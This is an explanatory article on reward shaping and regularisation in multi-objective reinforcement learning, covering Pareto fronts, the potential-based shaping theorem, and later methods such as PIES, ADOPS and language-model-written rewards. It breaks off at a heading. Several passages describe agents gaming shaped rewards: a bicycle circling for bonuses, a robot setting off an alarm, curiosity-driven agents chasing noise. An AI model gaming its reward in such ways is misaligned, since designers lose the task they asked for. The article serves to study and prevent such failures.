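# Reward shaping and regularisation in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and what they mean for safety

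## Rewards with several objectives, and two ways of adding to them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), the reward has several parts, one for each thing the designer cares about, such as finishing a job and not breaking anything on the way. Designers often add a shaping reward or a regulariser to this reward. A shaping reward is an extra reward that guides the agent towards good behaviour sooner than the original reward would alone. A regulariser is a term that restrains the agent's behaviour, for instance by keeping it close to behaviour that people already trust. Both can make learning faster or steadier, but they can also change what the agent does once it has finished learning. When one of the objectives is safety, that change may be intended or accidental.

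### States, actions and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At every step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state, with a probability that depends only on s and a, and pays a reward r. The agent's policy is its rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The rewards of an episode add up to the return,

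G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after five steps adds only about 5.9. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. Many algorithms look for it through Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties these values together: the value of acting now equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of what follows.

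*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a multi-objective Markov decision process as a Markov decision process whose reward is a vector with one number per objective. Returns and Q-values are therefore vectors too.

Take a robot that carries parcels across a department store. On the task objective it earns 12 points for arriving and loses 1 for each minute on the way. On the safety objective it starts at 0 and loses points for damage. The direct route runs through the china showroom and takes 2 minutes, but on half of all trips the robot knocks over a vase, which costs 20. A narrow service corridor takes 7 minutes, and the robot scrapes the paintwork every time, at a cost of 5. The path around the outside of the building takes 10 minutes and harms nothing. Without discounting, the returns are these:

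| Route | Task return | Safety return on one trip | Expected return (task, safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showroom | 10 | 0 or −20, equally likely | (10, −10) |
| Corridor | 5 | −5 | (5, −5) |
| Outside | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) |

### What a weighted sum can and cannot reach

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. All three routes are on it, since each gain in speed comes with more damage. (If the damage from scrapes in the corridor were 12, the showroom would dominate the corridor and only two routes would remain on the front.) The designer therefore cannot tell which route is best from the vectors alone, and needs a scalarisation, or utility function, which turns a vector into one number.

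The usual choice is a linear sum, which weights the task return by w and the safety return by 1 − w. The showroom then scores 20w − 10, the corridor 10w − 5 and the outside path 2w. The outside path wins below w = 5/9 and the showroom wins above it. No weight makes the corridor win. When the three points are plotted, the straight line from the outside path to the showroom passes through a task return of 6 at 5 points of damage, and the corridor, with a task return of 5, lies below it. Maximising a weighted sum is like lowering a straight edge onto the points from above. The edge can rest only on the parts of the front that bulge outwards, so no weight selects a policy in a dent, even if that policy is a good compromise.

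Tuning w by trial and error is awkward for the same reason. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.55 doesn't change the robot's behaviour, but raising it further to 0.56 makes the robot run into the china.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured the effect on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard grid test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. This version has a front of ten solutions that is concave throughout. Training with eleven different linear weightings found only two of the ten, one at each end of the front. The Chebyshev scalarisation, a non-linear rule that scores an option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, found three. In the robot's case, with equal weights and (10, 0) as the ideal, this rule does select the corridor. Pareto Q-learning, which stores sets of non-dominated vectors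 instead of reducing them to a score, found nine. The two linear solutions still reached about 97 per cent of the true front's hypervolume, a common measure of how much of the space of outcomes a set of solutions dominates, so that figure alone would not have revealed the eight missing solutions. In a second environment, with three objectives and a front of unknown shape, the linear weights found more solutions than the Chebyshev rule did, so a non-linear rule does not always help.

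Randomising offers a way around the dent. Suppose the robot tosses a coin before each trip and takes the showroom on heads and the outside path on tails. Its expected return is (6, −5), which beats the corridor. Hayes and colleagues report that if the agent may mix policies at random and the user cares about averages, mixtures of the policies that weighted sums can find are enough for any utility that rises with each objective. They also explain why people may refuse such mixtures. Patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and nobody should accept a small chance that the controller of a dam empties the reservoir onto a town. The coin-tossing robot breaks a vase on one trip in four, which it would never do if it always took the corridor.

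### Thresholds and budgets

Thresholded lexicographic ordering works without weights. The designer sets a threshold on one objective, usually safety, and the agent compares its options on that objective first. It treats all options at or above the threshold as equally good on that objective and takes the one with the highest task return. If no option passes, it takes the safest. With a threshold of −5, the corridor and the outside path pass but the showroom fails, so the robot takes the corridor, which no weighting could select. With a threshold of 0, it takes the outside path.

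A constrained Markov decision process resembles the thresholded ordering. The agent maximises expected task return while keeping expected damage within a budget. Algorithms commonly enforce the budget through a multiplier, a weight on damage that they adjust during training. With a budget of 5, the solution is again the corridor unless the agent can randomise, in which case it is the coin toss, because the budget applies to average damage. The two formulations also differ when no policy can meet the limit, since the thresholded ordering still ranks the options but the constrained problem has no solution.

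### The average trip and the single trip

When a utility function is nonlinear, it matters whether the designer applies it before or after averaging. Suppose the owner of the store tolerates up to 10 points of damage and considers anything more a disaster. The utility u is then the task return, minus 100 if damage exceeds 10.

Under the scalarised expected return (SER), the designer averages the returns and then applies the utility, which gives u(E[G]). The showroom's average return is (10, −10), which is just within the limit, so it scores 10. The corridor scores 5 and the outside path 2, so the robot goes through the showroom. Under the expected scalarised return (ESR), the designer applies the utility to each trip and then averages, which gives E[u(G)]. Half of the showroom trips score 10 and the other half, with a vase on the floor, score −90. The mean is −40, so the robot takes the corridor.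 The two calculations differ only in the order of the steps, and with a linear utility they always agree.

In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) recommend ESR where the outcome of each episode matters, and SER where only the average over many episodes does. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with two commuters. One has a relaxed employer and can make up for late days by arriving early on others, while the other pays a fine for every late arrival. Many safety problems resemble the second case, since leaving a vase undamaged on Tuesday does not repair the one broken on Monday. Researchers have nevertheless worked mostly with SER, and as of 2021 Hayes and colleagues described ESR as badly understudied in reinforcement learning.

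Part of the explanation is that the Bellman equation relies on rewards adding up, and a non-linear utility of a sum is not the sum of the utilities. A robot that has already done 8 points of damage today should treat the next 5 very differently from a robot that has done none, even if both stand at the same door. The common remedy is to include the rewards received so far in the state.

### Changing the pay and changing the objective

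In reward shaping, the designer replaces the reward r with r + F, where the shaping reward F depends on the state, the action and the next state. The agent still maximises expected return, but the return is now computed from r + F. The purpose is usually to speed up learning. A robot that receives no reward until it reaches its destination may wander for a long time before it learns anything, and a small reward for getting closer gives it feedback before it arrives.

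A shaping reward can also change which route the agent learns to take. At equal weights, the outside path scores 1 and the other two routes score 0. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 for passing a checkpoint on the direct line, inside the showroom, the showroom route scores 2 and becomes the best. Shaping rewards built from a potential assigned to each state provably avoid this in single-reward problems. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues warn that this guarantee may not hold when a non-linear utility is applied to the combined reward, and suggest that the shaping reward may need to be a separate objective. With a vector reward, the designer therefore also has to choose which component receives the shaping reward.

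A regulariser leaves the environment's payments alone and changes what the training objective says about the policy itself. In place of the expected return E[G], the agent maximises something like

E[G] + αH(π)  or  E[G] − βD(π, π_ref).

H(π) is the entropy of the policy π, a measure of how random its choices are, and D measures its distance from a reference policy π_ref. The coefficients α and β set the strength of these terms. One can also write an entropy bonus as a reward at each step, which makes it somewhat like reward shaping, but the size of that reward depends on how likely the agent was to take the action, while an ordinary shaping reward doesn't depend on the policy.

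The optimum of a regularised objective normally differs from the optimum of the return alone. At equal weights, the unregularised robot always goes outside. With an entropy bonus of strength α = 1, the best policy picks each route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so the robot takes the outside path about 58 per cent of the time and the corridor and the showroom about 21 per cent each. Expected damage rises from zero to about 3.2 points a trip. As α approaches zero, the robot again goes outside almost every time. A penalty on distance from a reference policy makes the robot safer if the reference is a cautious human driver and less safe if it is a careless one.

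Three questions apply to any addition of either kind. Does it change which policy is optimal? Does it change how quickly and reliably the agent finds a good policy, or how much damage the agent does while learning? And what did the experimenters measure? The shaped reward is a poor measure of performance because an agent can raise it by collecting bonuses. Separate scores for each objective are more informative, and some experimenters go further and use a hidden performance function, which scores what the designer really wants and is never shown to the agent.

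### Whether alignment needs several objectives at all

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) start from ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks that others had proposed for constraining such systems. The frameworks differ considerably, but all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. Vamplew and colleagues argue that each framework can be written as a utility function, but that the standard method of maximising the expected value of a single utility supports such decisions poorly. They propose keeping the utilities as a vector and selecting actions with a non-linear rule, as the delivery robot does with its damage threshold. Separate objectives also make mistakes easier to diagnose. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking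 a robot why it smashed a vase. If the robot had only one score, it could answer only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point, and its owner could then say whether the estimate or the priorities were wrong.

The reply is that one well-chosen number could express the same trade-off. If a designer can rank outcomes, the ranking is itself a score, and maximising a score is ordinary reinforcement learning. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued this in *Reward is enough* (2021), writing that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when the reply holds. Preferences must meet the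 four classical axioms of expected utility: they cover every pair of options, they contain no cycles, they do not reverse when both options are mixed with the same third one, and for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is equally good. Given these axioms, a scalar reward always exists, since the designer can set the reward at each step to the change in utility. However, that reward may depend on the whole history. A fifth axiom allows a reward that depends only on the latest step, by fixing how the preference between two histories scales when the same step is added in front of both.

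The reply succeeds when a utility applies to each trip, but not when the owner sets a budget for average damage. A utility that applies to each trip is an expected utility, so it meets the four classical axioms, and a scalar reward can express it as long as the robot's state records the damage so far. A budget on average damage can break the axioms. With a budget of 5, the owner prefers the outside path, (2, 0), to the showroom, (10, −10), which is over budget. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin, goes outside on heads, and follows the owner's chosen plan on tails. Choosing the outside path still yields (2, 0), but choosing the showroom now yields an average of (6, −5), which is within budget and faster, so the owner's preference flips. Bowling and colleagues use a reversal of this kind to show that constrained problems can violate the axioms. A weighted sum at exactly w = 5/9 does make the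 coin toss optimal, but it makes every other mixture of the two routes optimal as well, including those over budget. Budgets are not the only exception. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that scalar rewards which depend only on the latest step cannot express most multi-objective problems.

A defender of scalar reward can answer that a preference which flips in this way is incoherent, and that the owner should assign a value to vases instead. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this answer rules out in advance any goals that people cannot compare or measure on a common scale. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a direct response to Silver and his co-authors, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue partly on practical grounds that even where a suitable scalar exists, the people who must write it down will probably get it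 wrong the first time, and their priorities will change. There is some evidence for the claim about first attempts. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, in which a controller must move a piston so that the clutch engages both quickly and smoothly. The first study used one scalar reward that captured both aims implicitly, and its results were acceptable. The second tried several utility functions with different settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than any reported in the first.

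## A bicycle rewarded for balance, and the theorem on harmless shaping

The checkpoint bonus in the china showroom sent the delivery robot along a worse route, but the robot could collect it only once per trip. If an agent can collect a shaping reward repeatedly, it may never finish the task. The usual example is an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles.

### The bicycle that never arrived

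*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) explains how the agent learned to balance. At every time step, the agent received the lean of the bicycle, the first and second derivatives of the lean, and the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a punishment each time the bicycle fell. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. On average, the agents fell about 500 times before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

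An agent that falls over after 7 metres won't reach a distant goal by chance, so Randløv and Alstrøm added shaping rewards. With one of these, the agent rode in a loop and kept collecting the reward. Later accounts disagree about what this reward was for. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) describes a reward for staying balanced. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2015) describes a reward for progress towards the goal, though either kind can produce the loop.

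Suppose the bicycle starts four steps from the goal, and let γ be 0.99. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The bicycle can ride straight there, or it can circle for ever in four-step laps, with two steps towards the goal and two back to its starting point. The table compares these two choices. The middle column adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings the bicycle closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away, and the last column adds a bonus of 1 for every step on which it stays upright.

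| Policy | Goal reward only | With bonus for progress | With bonus for balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride to the goal | 9.70 | 13.64 | 13.64 |
| Circle for ever | 0 | 50.50 | 100 |

With the bonus for progress, each lap earns another 2 points before discounting. By the eighth lap, the circling bicycle has earned more than the one that went to the goal. Without discounting, its total would grow without limit.

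Circling is the optimal policy for either of the shaped rewards, so more training would only make the agent better at it. In course slides on the balance version, Brown University (2024) notes that circling becomes more attractive if turning towards the goal risks a fall. It suggests adjusting the scale of the two rewards as a possible remedy, but calls this tricky in practice.

A more direct repair is to penalise steps away from the goal. If each of these steps has a reward of −1, a lap gains 2 and loses 2. But the gains come first, so after discounting, a lap still has a net reward of about 0.04. The penalty also has to account for γ.

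### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that makes the books balance exactly. The designer assigns a potential Φ(s) to every state, and the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding this reward preserves the optimal policy whatever numbers the designer chooses for the potential. The proof needs only the definition of the return. Let the agent pass through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its shaping rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

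[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Multiplying out the brackets gives

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

The agent receives γΦ(s₁) for entering s₁ and pays back γΦ(s₁) for leaving it. The same happens at every later state, and the sum telescopes. After H steps, the only terms left are −Φ(s₀) and γᴴΦ(s_H). If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the second of these shrinks to zero as H grows, so

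G′ = G − Φ(s₀),

where G′ is the return with shaping and G the return without it.

Every policy starts from s₀, and the agent can't influence the potential there. The return of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, which leaves the whole ranking of policies unchanged. The equation holds on each ride as well as on average, because the proof doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. Mannion and colleagues write out the same derivation for each component of a vector reward.

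Q-values shift in the same way. If Q is the optimal Q-value in the original problem and Q′ is the one in the shaped problem, then Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the same.

We can now give the bicycle a potential equal to its net number of steps towards the goal. The potential is 0 at the start, 1 after one step forward and 2 at the point where the bicycle turns round. On the way back it falls to 1 and then to 0. The four shaping rewards of a lap are 0.99, 0.98, −1.01 and −1. Discounted, they come to 0.9900 + 0.9702 − 0.9899 − 0.9703. This sum is exactly zero, even without rounding, so the bicycle earns no net shaping reward however many laps it rides.

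On the direct ride, the first three shaping rewards are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. If the goal has a potential of 0, the fourth is −3, and the four discounted rewards also sum to 0. Riding to the goal is again worth 9.70 and circling is worth 0, but during training the agent now gets a positive reward on its first step instead of its fourth.

A good potential can make learning much easier. The ideal potential of a state is the best return available from it. The shaped Q-value of the best action is then zero in every state, and all worse actions have negative values, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Nobody knows these returns in advance, but Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. A poor potential may slow learning, but it doesn't change the optimal policy.

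### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also show that the potential-based form is necessary to guarantee that shaping keeps the optimal policy, unless the designer knows or assumes something more about the Markov decision process. For any shaping reward without this form, there is some combination of transition probabilities and task rewards for which adding it makes a bad policy optimal. The only other change to the rewards that always keeps the optimal policy is multiplying them all by a positive constant.

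The converse still allows other bonuses to be harmless in some environments. In the bicycle's world, a progress bonus below about 0.208 per step leaves riding to the goal optimal, even though the bicycle could still collect the bonus on every lap. But to find that limit, the designer must know the length of the lap, the distance to the goal and the reward for arriving. If that reward were 1 instead of 10, the limit would fall to about 0.021, and a previously safe bonus of 0.1 would make circling optimal.

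Later work has described the additional shaping rewards that such knowledge allows. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that every non-trivial environment allows some harmless shaping rewards that cannot be expressed using a potential.

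### When the episode ends

The term γᴴΦ(s_H) vanished because the bicycle was free to ride for ever. If the episode stops after H steps, the term remains, and the return becomes

G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + γᴴΦ(s_H).

The agent cannot change s₀, but it can often choose where the episode ends. Suppose the delivery robot is leaving the department store, with γ at 0.9, and the main door and the fire door are both two steps away. Leaving by the main door gives a reward of 10, and leaving by the fire door gives 8 because it sets off the alarm. The designer wants the robot to head for its van, so places near the van get higher potentials. The van is next to the fire door, which gets a potential of 5, while the main door gets 1. The starting point has a potential of 0.

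| Exit | Task return | Leftover γ²Φ | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main door | 9.00 | 0.81 | 9.81 |
| Fire door | 7.20 | 4.05 | 11.25 |

The robot learns to set off the alarm. If both doors have a potential of 0, the leftover terms disappear and the robot uses the main door.

Giving both doors the same non-zero potential isn't enough. If the main door is moved to four steps away, its task return falls to 7.29, still slightly more than the fire door's 7.20. With a potential of 5 on each door, the fire door keeps its leftover of 4.05, but the main door's leftover is only 3.28 because it is discounted over four steps instead of two. The fire door again has the higher total return, 11.25 to 10.57.

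The standard rule is therefore to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Forbes and colleagues credit Grześ (2017) with extending the theory to episodes of finite length. They also state a more general condition, that the remaining shaping rewards must add up, on average, to an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's next action.

Under the original theorem, the problem does not arise if the agent remains in the final state indefinitely. If the bicycle's goal had a potential of 4, the agent would lose 0.04 in reward for every further step it spent there, and these penalties would eventually cancel the leftover. If the simulator stops at the goal, the agent never receives the penalties, so the leftover remains.

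Accidents and time limits also end episodes. A robot that crashes near its goal will keep a bonus that should have been cancelled, unless the designer sets the potential of the crashed state to zero. When a time limit is part of the task, the potential of the final state must be zero wherever the agent is.

### Potentials over actions, and starting values

A potential over states can mark a state as promising, but it can't favour a particular action there, such as turning left. Wiewiora and colleagues removed this limit in 2003 by letting the potential depend on the action too. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) gives the resulting shaping reward as γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action.

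The same telescoping now subtracts a different number from each action's value, so Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Suppose the true values are 5 for turning left and 4 for turning right, and a well-informed adviser gives left a potential of 3 and right a potential of 0. The learned values are then 2 for left and 4 for right, so an agent that follows them turns right, even though left is better and the adviser favoured it. The designer can give more precise advice this way, but the agent has to add the potential back before comparing actions to recover the optimal policy.

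In a separate note, Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as a different initial guess. Consider two learners that go through the same experiences. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with all its Q-values at zero. The second receives no shaping, but its Q-value for each state and action starts at the potential Φ(s). Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects a Q-value in proportion to the difference between the new estimate and the old one. For the first learner, that difference is

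r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₁(s′, ·) − Q₁(s, a),

where max Q₁(s′, ·) is the value of the best action in the next state. The second learner's values are higher than the first's by Φ, so its difference is

r + γ[max Q₁(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q₁(s, a) + Φ(s)].

The two expressions are equal, so both learners make the same correction at each step and their values stay exactly Φ apart. If they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as most methods do, they also behave identically.

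This also shows why a potential is harmless, because the starting values in Q-learning eventually stop affecting what it learns, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state. If the learner stores its values in a table, a designer with a fixed potential can add it to the starting values and leave the rewards unchanged.

### Potentials that change during learning

In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko allowed the potential to change while the agent learns. Their shaping reward is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where the agent arrives in s at time t and in s′ at time t+1. The terms still cancel in pairs, and in a continuing task they leave only −Φ₀(s₀), the negative of the starting state's initial potential.

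If a state's potential can change over time, the program must record its value when the agent enters the state and subtract that same value when the agent leaves. Suppose the potential is 1 when the agent enters and rises to 3 before it leaves. The program added 1 to the agent's reward on entry, so it must subtract 1 on exit. If it looks up the current value and subtracts 3 instead, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails.

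A changing potential is useful because nobody has a good estimate at the start of how valuable each state is. One recent method, Bootstrapped Reward Shaping, derives the potential from the agent's own current estimate. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, the method requires changing only one line of code, needs no outside knowledge of the task, and speeds up learning in simple grid worlds and Atari games.

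### Turning advice into a potential

People rarely think in potentials. A driving instructor might want to reward every smooth gear change, and it is far from obvious which potential would do that. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to let the agent work it out. In their method, the agent learns a second set of values Φ(s, a) alongside its Q-values, using the negative of the advice as the reward. If A(s, a) is the advice, these values settle where, on average,

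Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

Rearranged, this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The left side is a potential-based shaping reward and the right side is the advice itself, so the designer seems to be able to use any reward and keep the guarantee. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent has nothing to add back and can follow its learned Q-values.

Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this is wrong. The sum of future shaping rewards does telescope, but an agent acting at time t begins its sum at t. Its Q-value therefore shifts by −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the current potential, rather than by −Φ₀(s, a). By then the potential has moved away from zero and differs between actions.

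The same conclusion follows without the algebra. Once Φ has converged, the agent is in effect receiving the original reward plus the advice, and adding arbitrary advice can change which policy is optimal. For example, if the advice gives a point for every step towards the goal, the agent goes back to riding the bicycle in circles.

No one had noticed the flaw because the original tests used good advice. In one of them, an agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the advice rewarded moves to the right or down. Behboudian and colleagues repeated this test and a second one, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and again the advised agent learned faster than an unadvised one. But misleading advice could leave the agent with a suboptimal policy. Adding back the current potential restored the guarantee, but then good advice no longer sped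 up learning, presumably because the correction removes most of what the advice contributed.

They proposed a simpler method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent keeps the value of the advice separate from the value of the task and uses the advice to bias its choice of actions. The weight of that bias starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero. In their experiments, PIES sped up learning when the advice was good and still arrived at the optimal policy when it was bad. The designer has to choose how fast the weight falls and leave enough training time afterwards for the agent to unlearn poor advice. Because the advice has no weight by the end of training, an agent advised to drive slowly near a school will keep doing so only if the task reward also favours it.

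### Letting the bonus depend on the action

Much recent shaping rewards curiosity by giving the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which helps in games where points are rare. These bonuses have led to new versions of the bicycle's problem. Forbes and colleagues cite the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent stays near a source of random events because each event is new to it. They also cite agents in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* that sought out danger, a behaviour known as "dancing with skulls".

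Forbes and several co-authors had already developed a way to give such bonuses without changing the optimal policy. The agent receives the bonuses during the episode, and a penalty at the last step cancels them all. This requires that episodes end and that no bonus depends on what the agent does later. In long episodes the penalty can become very large because it is discounted more heavily than the earlier bonuses. With γ at 0.99, the penalty needed to cancel a bonus grows by about 1 per cent for each step of delay, so cancelling a bonus of 1 after a thousand steps takes a penalty of about 23,000. A variant cancels each bonus after a fixed delay instead. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Forbes and colleagues found that neither these methods nor PIES outperformed an agent with the unmodified curiosity bonus.

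Their new method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), relaxes the potential-based requirement that the total future shaping reward be the same for every action. ADOPS lets it differ, as long as the best actions for the task remain the best and all others remain worse. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 8 for the task. If the second is also expected to earn 1 point of curiosity reward, its total is 9 and ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged. If it is expected to earn 5 points, its total of 13 would exceed 10, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 2. If a bonus would instead make a task-optimal action score below another action, ADOPS raises the bonus.

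The agent did better in *Montezuma's Revenge* with ADOPS than with the plain bonus. The ideal correction uses the task's true optimal values, but an agent that knew those would not need to learn. In practice, ADOPS uses two networks to estimate the value of the task reward and of the bonus, so the correction is only as accurate as their estimates.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers now ask language models to write shaping rewards, but an ordinary request doesn't ensure that the result is potential-based. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions in Python for agents in small grid worlds, where a typical task is to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They state that these rewards aren't guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. A one-time bonus for picking up the key can't accumulate, but it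 can still change which path the agent prefers. A bonus on every step is worse, because the agent can earn more by taking longer to finish.

Wang and colleagues found two recurring faults when they audited failed rewards. Sometimes the language model had misinterpreted the simulator's data, and sometimes the agent collected shaping reward while neglecting the task, as in the bicycle example. They check for the second fault after a short trial run. If the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent completes the task less than 20 per cent of the time, they warn the language model and ask for a revision.

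Success in a locked-room task rose from 2.3 per cent without shaping to 97.6 per cent with a shaping reward revised up to three times. In a harder corridor task, success rose from 31.2 per cent with the first reward to 86.7 per cent with the revised one, with large differences between training runs. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the feedback. When Wang and colleagues supplied the same instructions and warnings before the first attempt, none of six comparisons between revised and unrevised rewards remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

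Shaping did not help in every task. When the agent had to get past lava, it succeeded 64.4 per cent of the time without shaping, 38.2 per cent with the model's first reward and 54.4 per cent with the revised one. The results varied widely between runs, and we can't tell from success rates alone whether these rewards made a worse policy optimal or only made a good one harder to learn.

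## Deep Sea Treasure and power stations: shaping several objectives at once

The theorem on potentials assumes that policies are compared by a single return. When the return is a vector, there may be no single best policy to preserve, but shaping could still change which policies lie on the Pareto front. In 2017, Mannion and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping does not change the front. They then tested it on a submarine looking for treasure and on a group of electricity generators. The submarine learned the same policies with and without shaping, but the generators learned different ones.

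### Moving the whole front

Suppose the designer gives each objective c its own potential Φ_c. The telescoping argument then applies to each objective separately, so a policy whose return on objective c was V_c now has the return

V′_c = V_c − Φ_c(s₀).

The starting potential can differ between objectives, but it is the same for every policy, so all the return vectors move by the same distance in the same direction.

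Suppose the delivery robot's starting point has a potential of 3 for the task and −2 for safety. Shaping then subtracts (3, −2) from every route:

| Route | Original return (task, safety) | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Showroom | (10, −10) | (7, −8) |
| Corridor | (5, −5) | (2, −3) |
| Outside | (2, 0) | (−1, 2) |

The showroom is still 5 points better than the corridor on the task and 5 points worse on safety. Whether one policy dominates another depends only on such differences, and shifting all policies by the same amount does not change them. Shaping therefore cannot move a policy onto or off the Pareto front, even if the designer chose the potentials badly.

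The rule that final potentials must be zero applies to every objective. Otherwise, a dominated route may appear on the Pareto front. To prevent this, Mannion and colleagues suggest adding one more step after the last real one, which takes the agent into an extra state where all potentials are zero. The agent receives no ordinary reward for this step, only the shaping reward that cancels any remaining potential.

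### Shaping each objective or the weighted sum

The designer can also leave the individual rewards unshaped, compute their weighted sum, and add one shaping reward to it. Because the weighted sum is a single reward, the original theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the ranking of policies under those weights.

When objectives are combined in a weighted sum, shaping each one with its own potential Φ_c and weight w_c has exactly the same effect as shaping the sum with a single potential equal to the weighted sum of the Φ_c. In practice, the two options differ in how the guidance varies with the weights. A potential on the safety objective has no influence when safety has zero weight and full influence when safety has all the weight, while a fixed potential added to the sum is equally strong at every weighting.

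Mannion and colleagues expect separate shaping to help more when the objectives are only weakly correlated, and shaping of the sum to help more when they are strongly correlated. They also recommend shaping the sum for complex problems where nobody can think of a sensible potential for each objective. Separate shaping also has the advantage of working with algorithms that never reduce the vector to one number. The experiments don't test these expectations, because the submarine's helpful potential shaped a single objective while its misleading potential shaped the sum.

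### A submarine and ten treasures

Deep Sea Treasure is useful here because researchers know its true front. It is the grid test on which Shah and Jeewa's weighted sums found two solutions out of ten. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid of 10 by 11 squares and moves one square at a time. Every move subtracts 1 point from the time objective. When the submarine reaches one of ten treasures, it receives that treasure's value on the second objective and the episode ends. If it reaches none, the episode ends after 1,000 moves.

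Mannion and colleagues used two versions of Deep Sea Treasure, with the treasures in the same places but worth different amounts. Each column below represents a Pareto-optimal policy that takes a shortest path to a different treasure.

| Moves | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure, original version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
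| Treasure, convex version | 1 | 34 | 58 | 78 | 86 | 92 | 112 | 116 | 122 | 124 |

In the original version, most of the value lies at the far end, so the front curves deeply inwards. A straight line between its two end points gives a value of about 90 at 14 moves, but the treasure at that distance is worth only 50. In the convex version, the values rise steeply with distance and then level off, so the front bulges outwards and every policy on it is best for some weighting.

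The agents used Q-learning on a weighted sum of the objectives. Mannion and colleagues trained a separate learner for each of 100 evenly spaced weight settings, with the weight on each objective ranging from 0 to 1, and repeated the experiment 30 times. The learners moved almost entirely at random at first, and the probability of a random move fell by 0.2 per cent with each episode.

One group of learners had no shaping. A second had a good potential on the treasure objective. This potential rose along the sea floor from 6 at the start to 118 beside the largest treasure, and stayed near zero in open water. A third group had a deliberately misleading potential on the weighted sum. This potential increased towards the upper right corner, far from any treasure.

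### Measuring a front by its hypervolume

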